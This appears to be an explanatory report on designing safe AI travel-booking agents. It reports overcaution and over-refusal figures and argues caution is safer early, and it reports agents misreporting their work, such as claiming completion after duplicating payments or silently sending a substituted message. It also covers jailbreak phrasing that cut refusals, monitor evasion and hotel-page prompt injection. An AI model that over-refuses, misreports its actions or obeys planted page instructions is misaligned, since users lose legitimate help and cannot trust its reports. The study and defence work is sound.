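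Account enforcement comes last. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for abuse and acts against users who break its policies. This is too late to stop the first fraudulent booking, but it can reveal abuse that isn't visible in a single request. Forty hotel bookings in an afternoon with forty different cards are probably a sign of abuse, even though each booking would look ordinary on its own.

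Proactive refusals use some of the same tools, but the developer needs a way to decide when to drop them. Confirmations already catch many mistakes, so the relevant loss is what remains after the user has checked:

chance of error × chance the user misses it × unrecoverable loss.

If an agent gets 5% of transfers wrong and the user misses one error in ten when asked to confirm, a $5,000 transfer has an expected loss of $25, assuming a misdirected payment can't be recovered. If making the transfer by hand takes $3 worth of the user's time, the agent should refuse. Once the error rate falls below 0.6%, the expected loss is under $3 and the agent can ask for confirmation instead. By the 3/n rule, about 500 test transfers without an error would support that change.

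The size of a transfer matters as much as the type of task. For a $200,000 house deposit, the error rate would have to fall below 0.015%, and showing this would take about 20,000 tests without an error. These values are invented, but they suggest that a developer should relax a ban on transfers gradually, starting with small transfers to the user's own accounts.

### Operator's refusals in 2025

OpenAI reported in January 2025 that Operator refused 97% of the harmful agent tasks in an internal test. The harmful request came either at the start of a conversation or partway through. In a synthetic set of lawful but high-stakes tasks that Operator was supposed to decline, it declined 94%.

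These scores don't show how often an agent commits over-refusal, which means declining a harmless task. On a test set of conversations built for ChatGPT, Operator wrongly refused 45% of the relevant prompts, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. These percentages don't measure how many ordinary bookings Operator turned down. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release cautious, which brought some benefit. On a harder set of harmful chat prompts, Operator responded safely 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

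Four months later, OpenAI published results for the o3 version alongside the original.

| Test | Operator, January 2025 | Operator with o3, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
| Over-refusals | 30% | 13% |

The o3 version of OpenAI's agent refused more harmful tasks and fewer harmless ones, so it was better at telling them apart. Simply making the agent stricter would have increased both kinds of refusal. The o3 version still wrongly refused 13% of the harmless requests in this test, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

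### What later agents allow

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to refuse a longer list of tasks: gambling, buying regulated goods, transferring money between accounts, and researching personal data that people reasonably expect to stay private. It refused 98.5% of privacy-invading tasks and 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling.

ChatGPT agent refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version that preceded ChatGPT agent. These failures may not have led to unapproved transfers, because in a separate test ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. It also passed all ten manual tests in which it had to refuse to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on sensitive personal data, but ten tests are too few to rule out a failure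 rate as high as about 26%.

Anthropic and Google set different limits. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, in August 2025, it blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services and pirated content. The block prevents mistaken transfers, but it also stops the agent from looking up a bank's foreign-transaction fee for a traveller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, released that October, let developers choose whether an agent would refuse certain high-stakes actions or ask for confirmation. In December, Google announced that its Chrome agent would check with the user before opening sensitive sites such as banks. This gives users more freedom than Anthropic's block but relies more on their attention.

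OpenAI's 2026 tests of dots also put more weight on permission. One danger they covered was spending money or entering agreements "without sufficient approval", which treats approval as the main issue rather than the type of transaction. That doesn't establish that a dot will make bank transfers, but it fits the expectation that confirmations will replace proactive refusals as agents improve.

Whether an agent should refuse a request can also depend on who is asking. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, applies stricter limits on age-restricted goods and services when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A request for a nightclub ticket in Lisbon may therefore be acceptable from one user but not from another. The model can also refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

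### Why a model may refuse in conversation but not in action

In a conversation, the harmful part is usually the answer, such as instructions for a crime, and a model trained mostly on conversations learns to recognise requests for such answers. But an agent's first output may be a web search, which looks similar whether the goal is to replace a lost passport or buy a forged one. Agents are also often told to finish the task without asking questions, which may make them less likely to refuse.

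*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how agents respond to openly malicious requests. It has ten handwritten tasks for each of 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each of the 110 tasks has four versions, which differ in how much detail and help they give the agent, for 440 in all. The tools are simulated, so no emails are actually sent. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and send an order. The harmless counterpart asks it to find a consulate and report a lost passport.

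Scoring refusals separately from results shows whether an agent refused a harmful task or was unable to do it. A second model judges whether the agent refused, and mostly hand-written checks give points for each part of the task it completed. The harm score is the average of these points. The table shows results for four models without any attempt to get around their refusals.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harm score when it didn't refuse | Score on harmless twins |
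|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |

The harm score is roughly the share of tasks not refused multiplied by the score on those tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this is 14.8% × 91.0%, or 13.5%. Each of the four models did at least as well on the harmful tasks it accepted as on their harmless counterparts, so little other than refusal kept the models from completing harmful tasks.

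Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as requests for a text answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these requests, compared with 50.0% of the matching agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% of the text requests and 88.6% of the agent tasks. This supports the idea that models don't always refuse to do what they would refuse to discuss, although some of the difference may come from changes in the wording.

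In tests, a known way of phrasing requests to get past refusals cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. For harmful requests without that phrasing, a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%. Asking the model to reason before acting, as in ReAct, raised it from 48.9% to 61.7%. Developers can easily add both, but should check that the agent still completes harmless bookings.

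*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a real computer system inside a sealed environment. The benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks. Half require harmful work on the computer, such as disabling a firewall or deleting logs to hide an intrusion. The other half are familiar malicious prompts, such as a request for fake news. For the computer tasks, code checks the result, for example whether the firewall is off.

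Nine models attempted each harmful computer task once. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90.4% of the tasks through text commands and refused 1.9%. GPT-5 had the lowest completion rate, 42.3%, and refused 55.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 30.8% of the harmful tasks but none of the harmless versions, so it had been responding to the malicious purpose and not just to the technical operations.

Some of the computer tasks are ambiguous, however. One is to find a document and change a company's revenue figure to $5 million, which could be falsification or a routine correction. The 90.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often Gemini knowingly did harm. The tasks in *AgentHarm* are more clearly malicious.

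CUAHarm's best evidence on conversation and action comes from the 52 familiar prompts, because the models received the same requests in both settings.

| Model | Refused as a chatbot | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 82.7% |

Eight of the nine models refused less often as agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. GPT-5 refused two fewer of the 52 prompts, which could easily be chance, but GPT-4o refused 13 fewer. The agents were also instructed to try their best and not to give up easily, so some of the drop may come from those instructions rather than from working as agents. Real harnesses often contain similar instructions, so a developer can't assume that a model's published refusal rate applies to the finished agent.

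A low completion rate on harmful tasks can also make an agent seem safer than it is. When GPT-4o had to work with screenshots and a mouse, it completed none of the harmful computer tasks, but it refused only 11.5% of them. It usually failed because it couldn't operate the computer, so a better model could complete the tasks that GPT-4o tried and failed to do.

Tian and colleagues also had other models monitor the agents for malicious behaviour. The monitors caught about 77% of the harmful computer tasks on average and did much better on the familiar prompts. They usually caught fewer when they couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, since copying a folder of photos looks the same whether the agent is backing it up or stealing it.

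### The newest results

The models tested in *AgentHarm* and CUAHarm are now at least one to two years old, and recent models appear to do better. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult agent requests drawn from real use and found that it recognised harm and avoided harmful actions better than its predecessor, including when asked to commit fraud or help plan violence. It also refused fewer harmless requests.

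OpenAI now measures "safe completion" instead of refusal in these tests. An agent passes if neither its words nor its actions break the safety policy, so it can pass by doing the harmless part of a request. This suits agents better than counting refusals because it covers what they did, but the results can't be compared directly with Operator's 97%.

Newer models don't always score higher on refusal tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, gave an acceptable response 98.7% of the time in deliberately difficult conversations about non-violent crime and 93.4% of the time in those about violent crime. The older GPT-5.4 had scored 100% and 97.1%. The decline is small, and OpenAI ran the tests without its additional safeguards, but a developer should still repeat refusal tests before switching to a newer model.

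Safeguards may not work as well in always-on agents as in short sessions. OpenAI compared dots with Codex, its coding agent, on cybersecurity requests. Its safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks in both products. They blocked 87.5% of requests for high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex. The new harness evidently didn't weaken these safeguards, but these results don't show how well a dot would refuse to make a booking with a stolen card.

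### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose an AI travel agent receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 97% of the harmful requests, the rate Operator achieved on harmful tasks, and 2% of the harmless ones, a rate invented for this example. It would then correctly refuse 97 requests, miss three harmful ones and wrongly refuse 1,998 harmless ones. Only 4.6% of its 2,095 refusals would be correct.

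The agent isn't especially bad at judging requests. Harmless requests are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many wrong refusals. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false refusal rate, the share of refusals that are right is

r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h)).

The table shows how the result changes when one value changes.

| Case | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
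|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 97 | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| False refusal rate falls to 0.1% | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| Ten times as many harmful requests | 970 | 1,980 | 33% |

With perfect recall, the agent would catch three more harmful requests, but the share of its refusals that are correct would barely change. If this raised the false refusal rate to 3%, the agent would turn away another 999 harmless users, or 333 for each extra harmful request caught.

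Refusing could still be worthwhile if the harm is severe. If a wrong refusal costs a user $2 in time, the 1,998 wrong refusals cost about $4,000, or $41 for each harmful request refused. Preventing a $1,260 fraud is worth $41. Anthropic's constitution similarly describes treating a response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, while others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small.

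Stricter treatment of flagged accounts makes sense for the same reason. Suppose flagged users send 1,000 of the requests, and 50 of those are harmful. A strict setting that catches all 50 and wrongly refuses 10% of the rest produces 95 wrong refusals, so about a third of its refusals are correct. Applied to all 100,000 requests, the same setting would produce 9,990 wrong refusals. But an innocent user with a flagged account gets five times as many wrong refusals as other users.

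Wrong refusals also affect some users more than others. A traveller who asks for directions to a museum will rarely get one, but a journalist researching passport forgery may get them often, even when the average rate across all users is 2%.

A developer can look for such problems with pairs of requests, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did. In one pair, a user might ask the agent to find out which flight a former partner is taking, and to track a flight whose details a daughter has shared. In another, the user might ask it to pay with a card they found, and with one their employer issued. Each pair tests whether the agent refuses the harmful request and carries out the legitimate one. To confirm that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests, the developer would still need to test about 3,000 of them without seeing a wrong refusal.

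### What a good refusal contains

In an example from OpenAI, a user asked Operator to order chemicals that included a regulated substance, and it replied, "I'm unable to help with transactions involving regulated substances". Operator refused clearly and gave a reason without lecturing, which is enough for an order with no harmless part worth filling.

A proactive refusal should offer more, because the user has a legitimate goal. Suppose the user asks the agent to book the Lisbon trip and move $1,260 from savings to pay for it. The agent might reply: "I can't transfer money between bank accounts, because a mistake could be hard to reverse. I haven't moved any money or booked anything. I've found a flight and a hotel for $1,260 in total. You can make the transfer yourself in the browser, and I'll continue with the booking when you're done."

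This refusal tells the user what the agent won't do and why, and still gives them the search results. Its offer to hand the transfer over to the user would be wrong for a harmful task such as fraud, because preparing everything except the final click still helps complete it. The agent also needs to be careful with the seemingly harmless parts of a harmful task. Comparing fares to Lisbon is normally innocent, but not if the user has said they want to follow a former partner there.

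The agent's reason for refusing can be brief and shouldn't accuse the user, especially since most refusals may be wrong. A user who learns that the agent has a rule against bank transfers can make the transfer themselves or correct a misunderstanding. Someone told only "I can't help with that" may think the website is broken and try again.

The agent must also never claim to have done something it didn't do. If it refuses to email a hotel but reports the message as sent, the user may arrive at midnight and find nobody waiting. OpenAI tested a related kind of honesty by giving models tasks that needed web search when search wasn't available. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. The test involved a missing tool rather than a refusal, but in both cases the user needs to know that a step didn't happen.

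An agent can also be dishonest in a less obvious way, by doing a different task without telling the user. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, when asked to send an abusive message, sometimes sent a respectful one instead. That is better than sending abuse, but a user who isn't told about the change doesn't know what was sent in their name. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude must not deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise, though it doesn't have to explain every refusal.

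The harness can compare the agent's final message with the record of its actions. If the agent reports a completed booking but the record contains none, the harness should hold the message back and have the agent correct it. This check is just as important when the harm appears only during the task and the agent has to stop partway.

### The cost of caution

The argument for caution is strongest when an agent is new. A developer can loosen a strict rule later but can't undo a fraud or make a leaked home address private again. The victim of a harmful task also has no say in the agent's settings, whereas a user who is wrongly refused can usually do the task by hand. OpenAI took this approach with Operator, starting with strict refusals and cutting over-refusals by more than half within four months.

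Critics of over-refusal answer that someone who gives up on a careful agent may turn to one that buys without asking or obeys instructions hidden on hotel pages. *AgentHarm* reports refusal rates that differ greatly between agents. There is little evidence about how many users switch after a refusal.

Refusing a harmful task is less useful if a determined fraudster may find another tool, but that isn't a good reason for a developer to help. Some people will give up after a refusal, and the refusal can alert the company to an account it should review.

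The argument is much stronger for lawful tasks, because a proactive refusal is supposed to protect the user who receives it. In the $5,000 example, the expected loss was $25 with an agent that asked for confirmation and would be $250 with one that never asked. If more than 10% of refused users switched to the agent that never asked, the average loss across all refused users would exceed $25 even if the rest made the transfer by hand without a mistake, so refusing would do more harm than asking for confirmation.

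OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and it acknowledges that they cause friction for harmless users. It has tried to keep those users within its own products by making it easy to retry a refused prompt on a less capable model. This compromise is sensible when the danger comes from the model's skill, as in cybersecurity, but it would be a poor one for a bank transfer, because a less capable model is more likely to send the money to the wrong account.

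## Stopping part-way and undoing what was done

An agent that checks a task before starting can only assess what the request contains. "Book a hotel near the congress centre" is harmless, but the hotel's page may be a fake that collects card numbers, or someone else may book the last suitable room while the agent is paying for the flight. The agent then has to stop a task that it was right to begin, and may have to undo part of it.

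In an example from *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before checking whether a suitable seat was available, and none was. The agents reported the problem honestly, but the user was left without a flight.

### Harmless requests with harmful results

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) use "blind goal-directedness" to mean an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior. The table shows averages over nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

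| Pattern | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Post a file's text as a comment, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing | Send Julia the money the user owes, with no amount given | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
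| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In the task about Julia, GPT-4.1 sent the entire account balance of $2,350. Completion was lowest for the third pattern, partly because nearly half of those tasks can't be completed. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rate of harmful intentions, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%.

Shayegani and colleagues tested candidate tasks on several agents and kept only those that reliably triggered the fault. The 80.8% therefore applies to situations known to be difficult, and ordinary bookings would go wrong far less often. The reasons for the failures are more useful to a developer. GPT-4.1 went wrong on 76 tasks; it never identified the problem in 67 of them, and in the other nine it identified the problem but carried on. o4-mini wrote that full access was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then typed the insecure one.

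More planning at the start wouldn't have prevented most of this, because an agent can't plan around the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

### Why agents seldom stop later

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested the same weakness with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks with harmless instructions. In 159 of them the danger is already on the screen, such as a fake login page. In the other 141 it comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers counted the task as harmful if any attempt ended in harm.

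All six models with downloadable weights did harm on more than 90% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.0%. These rates count a task if the model did harm in any of three attempts, so they are higher than a user would see in a single attempt. Opus did harm in all three attempts on 89 tasks and in one or two attempts on another 55, so its rate per attempt was between 36% and 42%.

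When the two Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. Once they had started a task, they rarely reconsidered, even when the danger was plainly visible. Opus recognised one site as a betting site and still wrote the strategy guide the task called for. A booking agent that behaves this way might refuse to use a suspicious hotel site if the task began there, but not if a link took it there at step 20.

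Splitting a task between models made matters worse in one system that Ding and colleagues tested, where a coordinating model breaks the request into small jobs and a second model carries them out on the screen. The share of harmful tasks rose from 73.0% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone to 92.7% with GPT-5 coordinating and Sonnet at the screen. It was still about 91% with Sonnet in both roles, so using GPT-5 as the coordinator doesn't explain the rise.

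The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but that the split system had accepted. Sonnet did harm on 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and on 79.1% when given the list of small jobs instead. The choice of tasks exaggerates this gap, but it is plausible that splitting a task hides the harm. "Type this number into the second field" doesn't reveal that the number is a passport number or that the site has nothing to do with the hotel. Asking Sonnet to work out the user's aim from the list didn't help, as it still did harm on 86.1% of the tasks. A developer who splits the Lisbon booking between models should pass the user's original request to each of them.

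### Older and newer models

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues) tested ten older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 492 risky tasks. The danger came from the environment in 254 tasks and from the user's instruction in 238, so almost half the benchmark also tests whether agents refuse at the outset. Agents showed a risky intention in 84.9% of runs and completed the risky goal in 59.6%. On fake websites, the rates were 99.2% and 83.7%, and agents typically ignored the browser's "Not secure" warning.

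More accurate clicking would prevent some of the harm. Agents often tried to close a pop-up, missed the small X and clicked on the advertisement.

The most capable model in these three studies, Claude 4.5 Opus, is about a year old. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent stop or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. How well a model completed tasks poorly predicted how well it stopped when it should.

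Recognising a problem is also easier than acting on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks it couldn't properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but stopped correctly and for the right reason in only 40.6%. Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap.

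None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra. It probably does better, because it caused far fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests.

### Testing the obvious remedies

The simplest remedy is a safety instruction in the prompt. Shayegani and colleagues told agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, which reduced the average rate of harmful intentions from 80.8% to 65.2%. Telling them to pause and reflect before each step reduced it to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4's rate fell much further, from 63.3% to 21.1%.

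Ding and colleagues added a similar instruction on 50 tasks that Claude 4.5 Opus had failed in every attempt. With the instruction, Opus did harm on half of them, Sonnet's rate of harm fell from 98% to 84%, and a small open model didn't improve. Some of Opus's improvement may be luck, because the researchers picked tasks it had always failed. The instruction is only a few sentences long and seems to help stronger models most, so a developer should include it but not rely on it.

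A separate monitor can do more. MirrorGuard, which checks each step and corrects the agent's reasoning, cut the small model's rate from 100% to 24%, but the protected agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used an automated search to improve the harness. Rewarding the agent only for stopping raised its score from 45.3% to 93.8% on the terminal tasks used in the search. A separate search on customer-service tasks produced an agent that was no better at stopping on new tasks (25.0%), and its success on feasible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. When the researchers rewarded both stopping and completing feasible tasks, success on feasible tasks stayed at 59.4%. The Lisbon agent therefore needs paired tests too, such as the same booking with the hotel available and with the hotel sold out.

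### What should trigger a stop

Models seldom reconsider on their own, so the harness should force a check before every state-changing action. The check should compare the current page with the user's original request and the stored constraints. Any finding in the table should stop the action.

| What the agent finds | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint no longer holds | The fare has risen and the trip would cost $1,540 | Don't pay. Look for another fare, then ask |
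| Two sources disagree | The airline's page says 9 March and its receipt says 9 February | Don't book anything that depends on the date until the conflict is resolved |
| The next step would cause harm | The "passport scan" in the inbox belongs to someone else | Don't send it. Ask for the right file |
| A necessary part is impossible | The hotel has sold out | Pause the other bookings and look for a replacement |
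| A payment has an unknown outcome | The airline's site stops responding after the agent clicks "pay" | Don't pay again. Find out what happened |
| The same step keeps failing | A form rejects the passenger's name three times | Hand over to the user |

A page that tries to give the agent orders is a further reason to stop, and it needs defences of its own.

An agent can stop one action without ending the whole task. Shayegani and colleagues count an agent as safe if it removes secret keys from a document before uploading it, or reads two scripts before choosing which to run. Similarly, an agent that can't confirm the flight date can keep comparing hotels.

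### The flight is paid for and the hotel has sold out

Suppose the agent has bought the $780 flight, and the hotel then rejects the reservation because it has no rooms left. Before booking anything else, the agent should open the airline's confirmation to make sure the ticket exists, check that the hotel hasn't charged the card, and record any cancellation deadline.

Next, the agent looks for a replacement within the user's limits. With $720 left for three nights, any suitable room up to $240 a night would keep the trip within $1,500. The user approved a particular hotel, so the agent needs new confirmation before it commits to a different one, although it can place a free hold in the meantime.

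If the only room near the congress centre costs $270 a night, the trip comes to $1,590. The user can go $90 over the limit, stay further away or give up the trip. If the ticket is non-refundable, giving up the trip would waste $780 to avoid spending an extra $90, and few people would choose that. But the agent can't know whether an employer will refuse to reimburse anything above $1,500, so the user should decide.

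The agent shouldn't cancel the flight without asking, even if cancellation is free for 24 hours. A new ticket might cost more, and the traveller may be able to stay with a friend in Lisbon. Because the traveller may not reply before the deadline, a developer can add a question to the original confirmation: "If I can't find a hotel within your budget, should I cancel the flight while it's still free to do so?"

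The report to the user should separate what the agent did, what it didn't do and what the user has to decide:

"I've bought your flight for $780, but the hotel you approved has sold out. I haven't booked another one, and the hotel hasn't charged you. The only available room within 1.5 km costs $270 a night, which would bring the trip's total to $1,590. You can cancel the flight for a full refund until 3 p.m. tomorrow, Boston time. Should I book the room, look further from the congress centre or cancel the flight?"

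### Which steps to undo first

If the user gives up the trip, the agent should first undo the bookings that depend on others. For example, if it has booked a flight, a hotel room and an airport transfer to meet the flight, it should cancel the transfer first, then the room, and the flight last. If the process fails part-way, the user still has a usable flight, rather than a transfer booked to meet a flight they won't be on. A deadline can override this order, so if free cancellation of the flight ends in ten minutes, the agent should cancel the flight first.

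When the agent replaces a booking, it should generally secure the new one before it cancels the old one. Holding two refundable rooms for five minutes costs nothing, whereas the travellers in Liu and colleagues' example ended up with no flight.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically undoes an agent's actions when a task fails. The software logs every action and pairs each tool with its opposite, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If a step fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it undoes the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others, and reports any cancellation that fails.

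In one of the tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, as did an agent given written instructions on how to recover. An agent with the recovery software succeeded in two of three. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every version failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but these results give no reason to trust a prompt or a better model to undo earlier steps after a failure.

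This design also needs two changes for travel. It treats a tool with no known opposite as having no side effects, which is wrong for an email or a disclosed passport number. The agent should list such actions as permanent and offer a remedy, such as sending a correction to the colleague who received the itinerary. Undoing everything automatically could also forfeit a $780 ticket because no hotel room was available. The harness should automate only free cancellations that the user has agreed to, and ask about the rest.

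Few systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### How a traveller pays twice

Suppose the agent sends the airline a $780 payment and receives no reply. There are three possible explanations, and the agent sees the same timeout in each case.

| What happened | What an immediate check finds | If the agent then pays again |
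|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No booking | One ticket |
| The airline took the money, but its reply got lost | A booking | The check prevents a second payment |
| The airline is still processing the request | No booking | Two tickets |

An agent that simply retries will buy a second ticket in the last two cases. Checking for an existing booking first prevents this in the second case but not the third.

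Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions, using LIMBO, a set of simulated services that keeps a hidden record of every completed action. Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, with rates of 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Across the whole study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so their reports would not have alerted users to the duplicates.

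Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If the request never arrived, the agent has to send it again at some point to finish the task. If the request is only slow and hasn't appeared by then, the agent sees exactly the same things and sends it again, so both requests go through. Waiting before the check helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. Waiting two minutes reduced duplicates to 1% when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, but waiting an hour still left 16% when delays ran up to two hours.

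### Request keys and checks for existing bookings

The reliable solution is an idempotency key, a unique code that identifies the purchase. The harness creates and stores the key before the first attempt, then sends it with the payment. The airline's system records the key when it accepts the request. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the original result without charging the card a second time. The harness can safely retry until it gets an answer, even if the first request was only slow.

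When Li let every action in LIMBO carry a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new one for the retry. The harness should therefore manage the key rather than the model.

Each purchase needs its own key, and every attempt at that purchase must use the same one. Two travellers on separate tickets therefore need two keys. Some payment systems reject a reused key if the amount has changed. If the fare has risen from $780 to $812, the agent must find out what happened to the $780 payment before it creates a new key and asks for a new approval. Keys can also expire, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial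 Execution* that an expired key no longer makes a retry safe.

A key also does nothing unless the receiving system supports it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested small Llama models on 12 business tasks in which the confirmation got lost. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials. Adding keys eliminated duplicates on the three services that recognised them, but the other nine did not, so the overall rate fell only to 45.4%.

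An agent that books through an airline's website usually can't send an idempotency key. After a timeout, it should look for the booking in the user's account and inbox, and for a pending charge on the card. If it finds a booking, it checks the details and carries on. If it finds nothing, it should wait and look again, because finding nothing doesn't prove that the payment failed. If it still can't tell, it should hand over to the user, who can ask the airline. In LIMBO, some services offered no way to check, and the strongest models usually consulted a simulated human operator. They caused fewer duplicates on those services (13%) than on comparable ones where they could check for themselves (about 30%). However, the simulated operator always knew what had happened, and an airline's call centre may not.

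As a safeguard, the harness can count an uncertain payment as money already spent. A second $780 payment would then bring the total to $1,560, and the budget check would block it.

Developers should test for duplicates with a payment that succeeds but doesn't appear in the user's account for two minutes. *RetryBench* (2026) scores whether a retry was justified separately from whether it caused a duplicate. The Lisbon test should do the same, because an agent that pays again without knowing whether the first payment succeeded has made a mistake even if that payment failed.

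## Keeping web pages and emails from giving the agent orders

Suppose the owner of a Lisbon hotel adds a sentence to its listing that tells AI agents to recommend it ahead of every other hotel. A person who noticed the sentence would ignore it, but an agent may move the hotel to the top of its list even though the user didn't ask for this. This is a mild prompt injection, since the traveller still gets a room, but a criminal could use the same weakness to get a passport scan. The checks that catch a higher fare or a sold-out hotel wouldn't detect the injection, because nothing about the booking has gone wrong.

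### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary booking software keeps commands and data apart, so it stores whatever a customer types into the passenger-name field as a name. With a language model, however, the harness puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the hotel page into one long sequence, and the model has to work out which parts to act on. The harness can label the page as untrusted, but the label is only more text in the sequence. Training teaches the model to respect the label but does not guarantee that it will.

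The agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. An airline's form may require names without accents or a seat choice before payment, and the agent can't finish the booking unless it complies. It has to follow instructions that serve the user's task and ignore those that would change it, but the two can look alike. In an example from OpenAI, Operator was checking a user's inbox and found a message, apparently from the user, with a link to a survey to complete. Operator asked the user before opening the link, which was the right response because a sender's name is weak evidence of who wrote a message.

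In November 2025, Anthropic gave two reasons why browser agents are especially exposed to planted instructions. Any page, embedded document or advertisement can contain them, and an agent that obeys them can take many actions, such as filling in forms and downloading files. An agent comparing thirty hotels, for example, reads thirty pages written by strangers, as well as guest reviews.

### Instructions and training

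The easiest defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. OpenAI offers developers wording that tells the agent to stop when it sees a suspected injection, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. The wording also covers material that the user supplies but didn't write. If the user uploads the congress invitation as a PDF and it tells delegates to pay a deposit to a particular agency, the agent shouldn't treat that line as the user's permission to pay.

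Developers also train the model to resist planted instructions by exposing it to many of them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks for this purpose. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside specialists hired to break the system, and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models.

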